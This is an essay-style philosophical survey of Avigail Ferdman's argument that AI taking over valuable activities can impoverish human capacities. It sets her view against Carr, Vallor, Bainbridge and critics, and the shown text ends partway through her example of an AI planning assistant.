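# Avigail Ferdman on AI and the erosion of human capacities, compared with Shannon Vallor, Nicholas Carr and defenders of cognitive offloading

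## Carr and Vallor on what automation does to skill and character

Avigail Ferdman, a philosopher at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, argues that artificial intelligence which takes over valuable human activities risks weakening the capacities whose exercise makes a human life go well. Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, raised closely related concerns before her. Defenders of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce a task's mental work, take the other side. Carr and Vallor both build on the idea of deskilling from the sociology of labour, which is the loss of a skill, or of the chance to acquire it, because a machine now does the work that exercised it.

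### From the machine shop to the control room

The idea goes back to Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former metalworker. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, credits Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) with the deskilling thesis. Braverman argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. A machinist once read the drawing, chose the cutting speed and guided the tool. With a programmed machine tool, an office prepares the instructions, and the machinist loads the metal and watches. The knowledge moves from the machinist to the office, and the machinist becomes cheaper to replace. Sociologists have argued ever since about how general the pattern is, because the same wave of automation also created skilled jobs for engineers and office staff.

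Braverman cared mainly about power and pay. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what happens to the skill itself. In a five-page engineering paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she asked what work remains for the operator of an industrial plant once computers control it. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, which are essentially to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong.

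Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a display may respond like a novice. Yet operators will have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and running it demands more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall more readily what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

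Monitoring an automated system is hardly easier. Experiments on vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. If a company has installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people do, no person can check those decisions in real time.

Bainbridge also knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She proposed practical remedies, such as a period of hands-on control in every shift or regular time on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human to intervene, may require the largest investment in training.

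Bainbridge noted that nobody needs to take over where a machine can shut the process down simply and cheaply, so her argument applies only where people remain the backup. People now have that role in plenty of office work done with AI. *AI Automates Scut Work But Requires Increased Human Supervision* (Hendrick, 2026) uses her paper to make a fairly hopeful case that human thinking will matter more as the software spreads.

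### Carr on pilots and students

Carr (2013) brought these concerns to a general readership in *All Can Be Lost*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, and expanded them the next year into *The Glass Cage*. He begins by arguing that handing routine chores to software changes how people work and how they pay attention. He therefore rejects what he calls the "substitution myth", which a review for the London School of Economics explains as the belief that handing off these chores frees people's minds for higher pursuits.

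*How computer automation affects our ability to learn* (2013) quotes Carr on the two forms this change takes. In automation complacency, people's attention drifts because they trust the machine to handle any problem. In automation bias, they tend to believe the machine's output over other evidence, including what they see for themselves. Disengaged people practise less, so they lose skills or never gain them. Carr doubts that the market will correct this. "Learning requires inefficiency," he writes in an extract in The New Atlantis, and businesses that want productivity will rarely pay for it. Individuals also choose the program that makes their work easier.

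Carr's main example is the airline pilot. On February 12, 2009, a commuter flight from Newark was approaching Buffalo on autopilot when its speed fell too low. The controls shook to warn of a stall, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, and the crash killed everyone on board and one person on the ground. A few months later, an Air France jet lost reliable speed readings over the Atlantic, and its autopilot also disconnected. The crew put it into a steep climb until it lost the speed it needed to stay in the air. According to the account in The New Atlantis, American investigators blamed the Buffalo crew's failure to monitor their instruments, and French investigators described "a total loss of cognitive control of the situation". Carr thinks "human error" is an incomplete explanation, because pilots who fly by hand for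 only a few minutes of each trip have had little chance to stay good at it.

Two accidents can show how automation might leave a crew unprepared, but not that it makes flying more dangerous on balance. An autopilot could erode every pilot's skill and still prevent more crashes than it causes. The safety records of Airbus and Boeing give some reason to doubt that automation has made flying more dangerous. Airbus has traditionally given the computer more authority than Boeing has, yet a review of the book in MIT Technology Review points out that the two makers' records are "more or less identical".

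That would not fully answer Carr, because he has a second complaint. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher separates Carr's claim that automation often leads to bad outcomes from his claim that it makes the people who rely on it worse off in themselves. Danaher has doubts about the first argument and suggests that the second, which he calls the degeneration argument, may be the central one in the book. Better technology would address only the first. A perfect autopilot, for example, would remove the worry about crashes, but the pilot would still have lost an absorbing and difficult activity.

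Carr's claim here is about the good life. He draws on research in which the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre paged workers at random moments and asked how they felt. People reported deep engagement more often at work than in their free time, but at work they also more often wished to be doing something else. If people misjudge what satisfies them, their willingness to hand a task to a machine is weak evidence that they will be better off for doing so. Automation, Carr writes, often gives us "what we don't need at the cost of what we do". He wants people to reclaim their tools as "instruments of experience rather than production", a phrase from the book's conclusion that Boston quotes in a review also titled *The Glass Cage*. The paging research supports him only up to a point, because it concerns how engaged people feel, and someone could feel just as engaged by a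 new activity as by the one the machine took over.

Carr praises software that hands control back to the operator at frequent but irregular intervals to keep the operator alert, and he admires video games for building skill, as Christianity Today's *The View from the Glass Cage* reports. He does not want to abolish automation. The critic Evgeny Morozov thinks Carr says too little about politics. In the review that Downes summarises, Morozov complains that Carr attributes the embrace of automation to confusion, infatuation or laziness when it often comes from necessity, and so can only "moralize and blame". The criticism is partly fair. Carr appeals to individuals to reclaim their tools, but pilots do not choose how their cockpits are automated, as his own remarks about what businesses will pay for imply.

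Since 2025 Carr has extended the argument to generative AI, most directly in an essay on education. *The Myth of Automated Learning* (Nielsen, 2025) reproduces long extracts from it. Carr thinks the debate about cheating misses the larger harm, which is that students stop learning. A teacher sets an essay so that the student will read sources critically, weigh evidence and work out an argument. The finished paper lets the teacher judge whether the student did this, and it "can be thrown away" after grading. With a chatbot, the student can hand in a paper without doing that work. Carr therefore predicts that a B student with AI can produce A work "while turning into a C student". He quotes a student who admits to learning nothing but feels too far behind to manage without the chatbot.

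Students are in some ways a better case for Carr than pilots. An autopilot that dulls a pilot's skill still gets passengers to their destination, but nobody needs the student's paper, so there is no similar benefit to set against the loss. The student may also never acquire the ability, whereas the pilot once had it and could retrain. However, the extracts from the essay offer only an argument and one student's testimony, which don't show how common the problem is.

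Carr has also written about AI outside the classroom. In an essay excerpted in *The Erasive Age* (Nielsen, 2025), he argues that media companies earn more as their products displace direct experience of the world, and he ends by discussing people who use AI to shape their perceptions and structure their thoughts. An interview with him in *Writing, Friction, and Ghoulish AI* (Leake, 2025) covers the same theme of how complex activities become frictionless and superficial.

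### Vallor on moral skill

Vallor asks whether automation can weaken the abilities that make someone a good person, as it can weaken skills such as flying and essay-writing. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014; in print 2015), Vallor applies the sociologists' vocabulary from the debate about Braverman to ethics. Moral deskilling is the loss of the practised abilities on which good moral judgement and character depend.

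Vallor's argument rests on virtue ethics, the tradition, usually traced in Western philosophy to Aristotle, that puts character at the centre of morality. On this view, people become honest or kind through habituation, the slow acquisition of a skill or virtue through practice, correction and learning from others. A child who shares a toy because a parent insists may in time come to see for herself when sharing is called for, and to want to do it. The mature form of this ability is practical wisdom, which is good judgement about what a particular situation requires when no rule settles it. Someone visiting a sick friend has to notice whether the friend wants to talk, sense how much bad news he can bear, and keep her own distress in check. These are moral skills, and Vallor holds that practical wisdom cannot develop without them. A person who lacks them will do badly even with the best intentions,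 though having them does not guarantee virtue, since a swindler may also read people very well.

It follows that moral character depends on opportunities to practise, which technology can increase or reduce. Vallor applies this argument to three areas, beginning with automated weapons. Soldiers have to judge who is a legitimate target, whether the likely harm to bystanders is excessive, and when to hold fire. If machines take over those decisions, fewer soldiers will learn to make them. This is a moral version of Bainbridge's problem, because any officer who supervises the machines needs the judgement that only practice would have given.

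Responding well to another person requires attending to them, and habitually switching between screens may weaken that ability. Vallor's sources include an experiment by Eyal Ophir, Clifford Nass and Anthony Wagner (2009), which found that heavy media multitaskers were worse at ignoring irrelevant information. The tasks used letters and coloured shapes, so the results are weak evidence about how well someone attends to a friend in trouble. The study also compared existing groups, so the difference may arise because distractible people multitask more.

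The case of social robots builds on Vallor's earlier paper *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), which concerns machines that assist or replace people who look after the old, the sick or the very young. Most writers on the subject had asked how such robots would affect patients, but Vallor asked how caring benefits the carer. Someone who nurses an ailing parent has to learn patience and sympathy under strain, and a family that leaves everything to a robot would miss the chance to learn them. Yet a robot that did the hardest physical work could keep an exhausted daughter from becoming resentful and giving worse care as a result.

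Throughout her work on the subject, Vallor holds that technology could cause moral deskilling but also moral reskilling and upskilling, just as industrial automation destroyed some skills and created others. She calls the possibilities for reskilling and upskilling rich but "currently underrealized", and thinks that market and cultural forces do not at present favour them. Her paper proposes and illustrates a hypothesis, but it does not measure anyone's moral skill before and after a technology arrives, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

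### Technomoral virtues and the AI mirror

Vallor's book *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) proposes a remedy. The problem, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises it, is that technological change makes good character both more necessary and harder to cultivate. Drawing on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics, the book describes a dozen "technomoral" virtues, which are old human potentials adapted to new conditions. They include honesty, empathy, care, courage and self-control. Self-control means being able to choose, and ideally to want, the things that contribute most to a flourishing life. Vallor thinks that mobile devices test self-control more severely than the technologies they replaced, because they keep pornography, games, news and the office always within reach. The devices wear down the self-control that people need to use them well.

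Three philosophers discussed the book at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in March 2017, and the journal *Philosophy & Technology* printed the exchange in 2018. Howard Curzer, one of the three, objected that people need the virtue of care less as technology takes over the tasks of caring. This seems reasonable at first. Few people regret that they cannot shoe a horse, and if a virtue exists to get certain work done, it might become obsolete in the same way.

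Vallor (2017), in *Technology and the Virtues: a Response to My Critics*, flatly rejects Curzer's claim. She calls care "a fundamental moral skill" and says that people who lack it cannot hope to flourish with others. She welcomes automation if it lets people care better and more readily. She agrees with Curzer that robots may increase human caring, but says that nobody can assume they will, because the result will depend on the virtues of those who design, use and regulate the machines. Curzer's objection works if the value of care lies in the tasks it gets done. But if caring for one another is part of living well, as Vallor believes, people still need the virtue when machines do the tasks. Her reply mostly asserts this view and refers readers to the book for the argument.

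She also denies Curzer's charge that she is "rather pessimistic" about technology, saying that a pessimist would have told people to avoid it. But she concedes his worry that people may be unable to form any stable moral habits if social life changes too fast. She suggests that there may be an upper limit to how often new technologies ought to disrupt social life.

AI became central to Vallor's work in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), where she warned that machine expertise, "or the semblance of it", would become an increasingly attractive substitute for human wisdom, and that this time automation might not open new fields in which people can cultivate their own. She concluded that the only acceptable use of AI is to support human "moral and intellectual perfectibility". This condition is much stricter than Carr's, and taken literally it would rule out a great many harmless conveniences.

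Vallor's *The AI Mirror* (2024) compares AI to a mirror that reflects and distorts human thought. In a 2025 review of the book, Jaehoon Lee identifies her decisive argument as the claim that many current systems learn from records of what people have already said and done, while moral life continually requires people to work out something new. When Vallor described the planned book on a Carnegie Council podcast in 2022, she said that the "machine thinking" of its subtitle referred to people, whom institutions increasingly ask to fit their thinking to automated systems. She traces this process to long before AI, which speeds it up. She added that AI systems were not intelligent in the way humans are. Models have become far more capable since then, but her point about habit does not depend on their being weak, because a better substitute is more tempting and displaces more practice.

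In May 2024 Vallor objected to the word "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She argued that calling a system superhuman because it outperforms people at tasks treats people as performers of tasks, and she thinks this way of talking erases what is most important about being human. In September 2025 she gave a lecture named after her book at a New York church, as Ferguson (2025) reported in *Reflections on 'the AI mirror'*. Like her 2014 paper, the book allows for both harm and benefit. In a passage quoted by Physics World, it says AI could still "strengthen our humane virtues" if people choose to build it for that purpose.

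Individuals cannot make this choice alone, and Vallor has become critical of her own tradition on this point. On the podcast she complained that most ethical theories, including Confucianism, treat morality as a matter of individual character and decisions, and so offer little help to communities that must decide together which technologies to live with.

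## Ferdman's argument that unused capacities make a life worse

Carr and Vallor describe abilities that people may lose to machines. In *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances*, Ferdman (2023) tries to explain why losing them would be bad for the person. She argues that people's lives may be worse when their capacities go unused, even if they never miss them. *Philosophy & Technology* published the paper online in December 2023 and in print in 2024.

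Ferdman starts from perfectionism, the view that people live well by excelling at what makes us human, whether or not they want to. Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza and Marx all held this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). Hedonists judge a life by its pleasures and pains, and desire theorists by whether the person gets what they want. A perfectionist can hold that someone who enjoys life and gets everything they want is still missing something.

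Ferdman uses Developmental Perfectionism, in which flourishing consists in developing core human capacities and exercising them competently. The core capacities she lists are to know, create, relate to others morally and socially, use the body and exercise the will. She gives the will a special place because developing any of the others takes effort. Everyone shares these capacities, but people may develop them in very different ways, so no particular activity is required.

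For Ferdman, an opportunity that someone never takes up adds nothing to that person's flourishing. In Martha Nussbaum's better-known Capabilities Approach, the standard is whether people have certain opportunities, and they decide for themselves whether to take them up.

### Everest by helicopter

Ferdman borrows the structure of her argument from Gwen Bradford, a philosopher at Rice University, who divides human activity into three parts:

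capacity → activity → output

People exercise the capacity to know by weighing the reasons for and against a claim, and the proper output is knowledge. Bradford counts a false belief, the wrong output, as bad in itself.

For Ferdman, the output alone is not enough. A climber and a helicopter passenger may both stand at the top of Mount Everest, but the value of being at the summit comes from the work of reaching it, and only the climber has planned the route, used her body and kept going when it was hard.

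Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, doubts that even the climb is good in itself for the climber. He asks what good is left without the pleasure of success or the beauty of a skilful ascent, when the climb is a clumsy, joyless slog to a place of no particular value. In his view, effort benefits people when it brings about something worthwhile. Much of the work that machines take over is also a joyless slog, and its difficulty alone may not be a reason to keep doing it.

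Ferdman adds a fourth part at the front of Bradford's scheme:

affordance → capacity → activity → output

An affordance is an action that an environment allows or invites a particular agent to take. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in 1979. A staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a newborn. A person's field of affordances is the set of actions that their environment invites from them. People seldom think of an action that their surroundings offer no opportunity for, so the capacity it would exercise goes unused.

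Once affordances are considered, an unused capacity may be partly the result of how somebody designed a product, whereas on Bradford's three-part scheme it can look like a personal failing. Ferdman's examples include social media platforms that score every post by its popularity. Users can still have a subtle conversation there, but the design encourages them to post for likes, and they may come to exercise their social capacities in a cruder way.

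### From a missed good to a harm

All this shows only that people with idle capacities miss out on something good. Ferdman wants to show that they may also suffer something bad. Kauppinen explains that lacking a good, such as happiness, adds nothing to a person's well-being, while something bad in itself, such as unhappiness, reduces it.

Ferdman accepts that leaving a capacity unused on some occasion makes a life neither better nor worse. In her view, capacity impoverishment does make a life worse. This is the underdevelopment or decline of a core capacity through too little exercise. She gives two explanations of why it is bad, which differ about where the harm lies.

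One explanation, which she takes from Kauppinen, is that the harm of a stunted capacity lies in what it produces or fails to produce. Children whom a totalitarian state keeps ignorant may be happy and even successful in practical matters, but they will fail to understand important parts of the world and may wrongly believe that they do understand them.

The other explanation, from the University of Bern philosopher David Machek, concerns waste. *Vice and Impoverishment* (Machek 2022) includes the example of talented children who never get the education that would develop their talents. Machek thinks that wasting their potential harms them. As Ferdman reads him, this impoverishment is bad in addition to the loss of anything the children might have achieved.

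Kauppinen supports Ferdman less than she suggests. He argues that people who are not using their reason cannot be failing at it, and that ignorance is not bad in itself. In *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain* (2023), he calls the failure to exercise such a capacity "only privatively bad", meaning that it adds no value to a life but does not make it worse in itself. He allows in a footnote, however, that someone who never reasons at all fares badly. In his view, the clear harm begins when people inquire badly and also get things wrong. A weakened capacity to know would therefore harm people who still rely on it, but not necessarily those who have stopped using it.

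Machek gives Ferdman more support, but he also sets limits. An adult who never learned chess simply lacks a skill, and Machek thinks a lack is bad in itself only when it involves loss or waste. A philosophy professor with dementia has lost abilities. A young pianist who loses a hand just before becoming a virtuoso has also wasted his years of practice. By this test, a novelist whose ability fades through disuse has lost something, and a gifted student who never learns to write has wasted something. Someone who had little prospect of writing well has probably suffered neither.

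Waste is also very common. Nobody has time to develop every talent, so if each neglected one counted as a harm, even the fullest life would contain many harms. Machek's argument is more convincing about a life with no worthwhile intellectual pursuits, and Ferdman extends it to lives without social, creative or "willful" ones. Lacking any such pursuits is much more serious than losing the ability to write a good first draft.

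Bradford rejects the idea that a blocked capacity is bad in itself. In her example, as Machek recounts it, Einstein's mind is twice as good as an average person's, but something holds it to half its power. He now thinks exactly as well as the average person, and if that person is doing fine, it seems odd to say that Einstein is doing badly. Machek replies that the blockage can be bad for Einstein even if he is as well off as the average person. If the average person has two units of well-being, Einstein might get four for his superior capacities and lose two because they are blocked, which also leaves him with two.

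But Einstein would also have two units if we counted only the thinking he actually does. Calling the gap a harm rather than a missed good makes no difference to how well his life goes overall. The distinction matters only if the harm can make a life's overall value negative, and Machek believes that some severely impoverished lives are worse than death. Most people who let software write their letters have lives far better than that, so for them Ferdman's case is about as strong if the loss is a large missed good.

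### ChatGPT in the four-part framework

Ferdman applies the framework to ChatGPT. The affordance is that a user can hand over part of the work of writing, the capacity at stake is the capacity to create, and the activity is struggling with an idea until it comes out right. On this struggle, Ferdman quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who describes a first draft as an original idea badly expressed and says that the writer's dissatisfaction with it directs the rewriting. Someone who begins with a generated draft lacks that dissatisfaction as a guide.

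Ferdman holds that even if a chatbot's output is an excellent text, it is "of nil value to the user", for the same reason that the helicopter passenger gains nothing from being on the summit. Her claim is about the user's flourishing, so the text may still inform its readers or earn its user a promotion. Better chatbots do not weaken the argument, because she already grants that the text may be good.

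Using AI to generate a single text makes the user's life neither better nor worse. Harm would come if long-term reliance on the tool weakened the user's capacity to create.

Using the same tool might also exercise a person's creativity. A writer can give the chatbot notes or part of an early draft and ask it for objections, related points and passages that need clarifying. She then has to decide what to do with the answers, much as she would after talking to a colleague. Ferdman thinks this kind of prompting could be part of a creative task, and that a chatbot might encourage creative activity in some people and discourage it in others.

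Ferdman also describes students who might use ChatGPT for an assignment because failing academically would push them into economic insecurity. If they would otherwise have wanted to do the writing themselves, she counts their unused creativity as waste and attributes it to society as well as to ChatGPT.

Ferdman's framework clearly settles the cases of someone who submits a generated essay untouched and someone who uses a chatbot only to find holes in her own argument. Many users fall in between, such as those who rewrite half of a generated draft. Ferdman notes that exercise may come in degrees but sets the matter aside, so she does not specify how much rewriting would be enough.

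Ferdman calls her analysis of ChatGPT and self-driving cars "speculative" because both technologies were at an early stage. She also says that whether ChatGPT will increase or reduce opportunities for creativity is beyond the scope of her paper. She uses the example to explain how a harm could arise, but gives no evidence of how often it does.

### Capacities and virtues

Ferdman evaluates the exercise of innate capacities, whereas Vallor, as a virtue ethicist, evaluates dispositions of character. Machek uses Aristotle to explain the distinction. A capacity can lead to good or bad results, as when someone uses cleverness to run a charity or a fraud. A disposition is a capacity that training has shaped so that it reliably leads to one or the other. Honesty is a disposition, and the ability to reason about what to tell people is a capacity.

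Ferdman's and Vallor's theories overlap a good deal in practice. Ferdman draws on Vallor when she says that friendship takes empathy and patience, and she includes intellectual virtues such as humility and courage in the capacity to know. Both philosophers think people need practice, and both would have reason to worry about a family that leaves all its caring to a robot.

Ferdman's theory covers more activities than one concerned only with character. Walking to the shops exercises the body, and writing a poem exercises the capacity to create, whether or not these activities improve the person's character. Ferdman would see a possible loss even for someone honest, kind and brave if she relied on machines to get around and to write.

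Ferdman and Vallor also appear to differ about remedies. Ferdman argues that Vallor's virtue of self-control is not enough when companies design their products to capture attention, and wants political philosophy to examine the institutions responsible. This criticism fits the emphasis of Vallor's 2016 book. But Vallor has since complained that most ethical theories say too little about collective choices, so the two now disagree less than the contrast between capacities and virtues suggests.

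### Why these capacities?

Ferdman says at the outset that she is applying perfectionism to technology, not defending it. Her conclusions therefore depend on a theory that many philosophers reject.

Bradford (2016) defends perfectionism, but in *Problems for Perfectionism* she acknowledges that perfectionists have no satisfying explanation of why developing the human essence is valuable, which she calls the "deep problem". She replies that every theory of well-being faces a similar puzzle. A hedonist, for example, also has to stop explaining at some point and say that pleasure just is good. This reply is a reasonable defence against rival theories, but it gives no positive reason to choose perfectionism.

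It is also hard to say what human nature is. Gilabert points out in *Perfectionism and Dignity* that the common proposals all face serious objections. Some critics think that biology has no place for a human essence, and some distinctively human capacities don't seem to benefit the people who have them.

In *Perfection and Success*, Hasko von Kriegstein asks readers to imagine discovering that discriminating against outsiders is a central human capacity. He suspects that most people would sooner give up perfectionism than agree that such discrimination is valuable. Perfectionists can always adjust their account of human nature to exclude unwelcome capacities, but a list of capacities chosen to fit what they already value can't count as evidence for their theory.

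Ferdman's list is open to this objection. She reports that scholars generally agree on it, but she gives no test that a capacity must pass to be included. Deceiving people takes skill and effort too. She can exclude it because she requires a valuable output, but then the list depends on a prior judgement about what is valuable far more than on human nature.

Kauppinen proposes a version of perfectionism that does not depend on human nature. He asks which capacities define who a particular person is, and his answer includes at least reason and the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. If someone manipulates a man into wanting something, the desire is not fully his own, because the manipulation bypassed his reasoning. Kauppinen takes this to suggest that how people reason is part of who they are, and so part of what is good for them.

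His version would preserve much of what Ferdman says about knowledge. It would support less of what she says about walking, unless she could show that using the body also defines who someone is. It would also count relief from misery as a benefit in its own right. Ferdman acknowledges that a self-driving car could spare people the stress of driving, but stress has no obvious place in her four-part framework.

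### The contented user and the saved hour

Ferdman argues in a footnote that wasting a capacity is objectively bad, even for people who are happy to let it decline, because a good life depends on both how well-off people feel and how far they realise their potential. If so, contentment does not cancel the loss. But because contentment also counts, a person who is much happier without a task may still be better off overall.

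Machek supports the reply with the case of an eagle born in a zoo. It has never flown freely or hunted, but its keepers look after it well and it shows no distress. Many people would hesitate to say that it is faring well, and Machek thinks this is because it cannot live as an eagle.

The case is persuasive, but it may disturb us partly because somebody put the eagle in a cage. A woman who lets a chatbot write her reports so that she can spend more time gardening has made a choice the eagle never had. Machek himself describes a pianist whose family forced him into a musical career, and who may feel liberated when he loses the ability to play. Machek leaves open whether the loss harms him.

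The gardener example also suggests an objection that Ferdman considers at the end of her paper, which is that a machine may take over one activity and free up time for another. Someone who orders groceries by delivery robot might go to the gym instead of walking to the shop, and someone who saves an hour with ChatGPT might spend it composing music. The composer could lose some skill at writing but keep her capacity to create intact, which would be deskilling without capacity impoverishment.

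Ferdman answers that a repeated activity may become an established practice, both for the individual and for society. Suppose people get used to summoning self-driving cars. Cities then build roads and lanes to suit the cars, walking becomes less pleasant, and people depend more on deliveries and on working from home. That gives cities even less reason to make room for pedestrians. Even someone who never wanted a self-driving car may then find it harder to get around on foot.

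This is an empirical claim, and its plausibility varies with the technology. Ferdman cites transport research suggesting that self-driving cars may replace some walking and cycling, and a road takes up space that pedestrians could have used. She offers no comparable evidence that people who stop writing their own drafts also stop making other things, and a chatbot does not take away their means of doing so. Her answer would apply to writing if schools and employers came to expect the speed that chatbots allow, but that too would need evidence. Even for walking, her answer shows only that people may have fewer chances to use their bodies in daily life, not that those who go to the gym have impoverished physical capacities.

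### Wittingslow on digital technology

The paper covers only digital technology. In *Building Perfectionist Ethics into Action-theoretic Accounts of Function* (2024), Ryan Wittingslow, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, calls the distinction between digital and other technologies "poorly motivated". A hammer and a phone both invite some actions and rule out others, and he sees no difference in kind between them.

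Wittingslow's commentary is otherwise enthusiastic, and he thinks the restriction wastes a good idea. Philosophers who study the function of tools can explain that a Tomahawk cruise missile is a good bomb because it does what its designers intended and people can use it that way. They have more trouble saying whether the missile is good at all. Wittingslow suggests that Ferdman's framework could help, because it can be used to assess whether using an object develops capacities worth having. Engineers could assess a bridge or a kettle in the same way.

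Ferdman replied within weeks in *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances* (Ferdman, 2024). She concedes that there is no analytic reason to separate digital technology from other technology, but defends the distinction on moral grounds. Digital products can spread extremely quickly and affect a whole society. She worries that the way companies now design them narrows the field of affordances more than other technologies do, and that people may then stop valuing the capacities they no longer use. A navigation app, for example, tells users where to turn, so they no longer have to gather information from their surroundings and work out a route. Many digital products are also easy to use or even addictive, which may weaken the will that the other capacities depend on.

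She presents this as the sketch of an argument, and the comparison needs the most support. Her earlier paper contains a counterexample. In it, she warns that cities built around self-driving cars could repeat what happened when planners divided up public space for ordinary cars and pushed pedestrians to the margins. Those cars were not digital, yet they changed what people could do in their own streets for generations.

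## Ferdman's argument that deskilling lies in the environment

In her reply to Wittingslow, Ferdman worried that people may stop valuing the capacities they no longer use. She developed that worry into a full argument in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, which *AI & Society* published online in November 2025 and in print in 2026. She argues that people develop their capacities largely in response to their surroundings, so if AI takes over much of what the people around them do, their own capacities could weaken even if they want to keep them.

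Ferdman had made the political side of the argument earlier, in *A perfectionist basic structure* (2019), which held that perfectionism is also a view about what people owe one another. A society's basic structure, a term from the American philosopher John Rawls, is the set of main institutions that shape people's chances in life. Ferdman wanted this structure to make room for diverse life experiences and to spread opportunities across physical space in a way that creates open-minded environments. Otherwise, she argued, rich or lucky people gain an unfair advantage in developing their capacities. A wealthy family can pay for travel and tutors, for example, while a poor one depends on what the neighbourhood offers. In 2025 she extended the point to software and called protecting people's capacities "a moral obligation we have to others".

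### How people acquire a capacity

Ferdman models the core capacities on skills. Skills involve agential control, the ability to initiate an activity oneself and adjust it as it unfolds. A good violinist, for example, decides to play, listens to the result and adjusts her bowing. But something in the surroundings triggers a habit, as when someone picks up a phone because it buzzed.

People gain this control through habituation, which takes years of attempts, mistakes and disappointments. Ferdman stresses that it also requires other people. A good mentor teaches both the technique and why the skill is worth having, until the novice shares that value. Families, colleagues and fellow citizens do the same on a larger scale. She thinks this works best in person, because people come to recognise one another as moral beings partly through voice and gaze. She allows that people might learn to share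 a value entirely online, but expects it to be much harder.

AI could interfere with this process. If software handles the routine cases and leaves people only the exceptions, they lose the practice that would have prepared them for the exceptions, as Bainbridge said of plant operators. They may also ask a chatbot what they once asked a colleague, and so learn less from each other. And because the software lets them skip the effort, they exercise the will less.

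The damage may then reinforce itself. Someone who has only reasoned shallowly hasn't learned from experience what deeper reasoning is worth, so she has little motive to attempt it. If enough people are in her position, the next generation will have fewer mentors and less encouragement. Ferdman concludes that only "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Carl Mitcham, could maintain their capacities by willpower alone.

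Ferdman therefore judges the environment, which is capacity-hostile if it narrows people's opportunities to develop and exercise the core capacities, and capacity-conducive if it encourages them to do so. Her examples of what a conducive environment needs include public libraries, community centres and good public spaces. To assess an AI system, she would look at the range of activities it encourages and how much it involves the user's body and other people.

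Plenty of automation passes this test, and Ferdman mentions the washing machine, which frees people from drudgery. She worries when the narrowing is systematic and lasting and discourages people from making up the loss elsewhere. She also worries that small losses add up. A person who lets an app choose her route may lose very little, but she may also delegate her writing, searches, decisions and entertainment.

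This cumulative claim is plausible but hard to check. Each product could be harmless alone while the products' combined effect is harmful, and Ferdman offers no way to measure that effect or to tell when the environment has become too narrow. The claim would give little guidance to a regulator assessing a single app.

### Where skill ends and capacity begins

Ferdman accepts that skills have become obsolete throughout history. Losing the ability to hunt, weave baskets or write code may be harmless, and may free time to learn something else. But she thinks the loss of a core capacity, such as the capacity to know or to form relationships, is always worrying.

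Ferdman's claim about capacities follows almost directly from her perfectionism. It is much harder to say when lost skills add up to a lost capacity, because people can exercise a capacity only through particular activities. They exercise creativity, for example, by writing songs or designing gardens.

Ferdman's examples leave unclear whether a skill such as navigating is itself a capacity or only a way of exercising one. In the 2025 paper she lists navigating, writing and composing music, alongside hunting and basket-weaving, as kinds of expertise. Yet in her reply to Wittingslow she feared that apps might make "the capacities involved in navigation" redundant, and in 2023 her main example of a threat to the capacity to create concerned writing. If navigating counts as a capacity, basket-weaving may count too, and then almost any lost skill is a cause for worry. If navigating is only one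 way of exercising the broad capacity to know, then on Ferdman's theory a driver who follows her phone's directions all day and reads history all evening has lost nothing that matters.

Ferdman's best reply is to treat each skill as one way to exercise a capacity and ask whether enough other ways remain. This fits her point about accumulation but weakens her worry about any single technology. To keep navigation on the list, she would have to show that people who stop navigating for themselves also stop using similar abilities elsewhere, or that navigation exercises an ability that few other activities do. The second may be true, since building a mental map of a city is an unusual task, but she would still have to explain why this ability is central to a human life.

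*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference abstract, instead distinguishes between kinds of skill. It accepts the use of robot vacuum cleaners and pocket calculators but objects to relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay. Drawing on debates about the aims of education, it argues that people should avoid losing "fundamental skills". This approach needs an account of what makes a skill fundamental, but it can start without a theory of human nature. The essay example is also helpful because a student's first essay and a professor's fiftieth are much the same task, but the student is still learning how to do it. Ferdman's account of habituation could explain why that matters, though she doesn't build it into her distinction between skills and capacities.

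### Planning a life with an assistant

Ferdman's main example is the artificial personal assistant, a language model that people use to organise their days and think about their lives. Ferdman cites Zao-Sanders's 2025 ranking of AI uses, in which "organizing my life" came second and "finding purpose" third.

Ferdman takes her account of planning from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that plans settle which option to pursue and coordinate a person's activities with each other and with other people's. Someone who decides to retrain as a nurse, for example, must then fit the course around her job and her children. Ferdman also draws on the philosophers Heyd and Miller, who think that life plans partly make people who they are. On that view, people who outsource their planning also outsource part of deciding what sort of person to be.

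Suppose a user asks an assistant for a plan to find a partner. The assistant proposes one and helps her refine it to suit her preferences, and she carries it out. Ferdman says this user has followed a plan without forming one. The user did not do the settling or coordinating herself. She responded to the assistant's output, and Ferdman considers responding in this way more like a habit than a skill. Even if the plan is good and fits the user's values, Ferdman thinks following it is less good for her development than forming her own. If the plan fails, the user can also blame the assistant and miss the chance to learn from her mistake.

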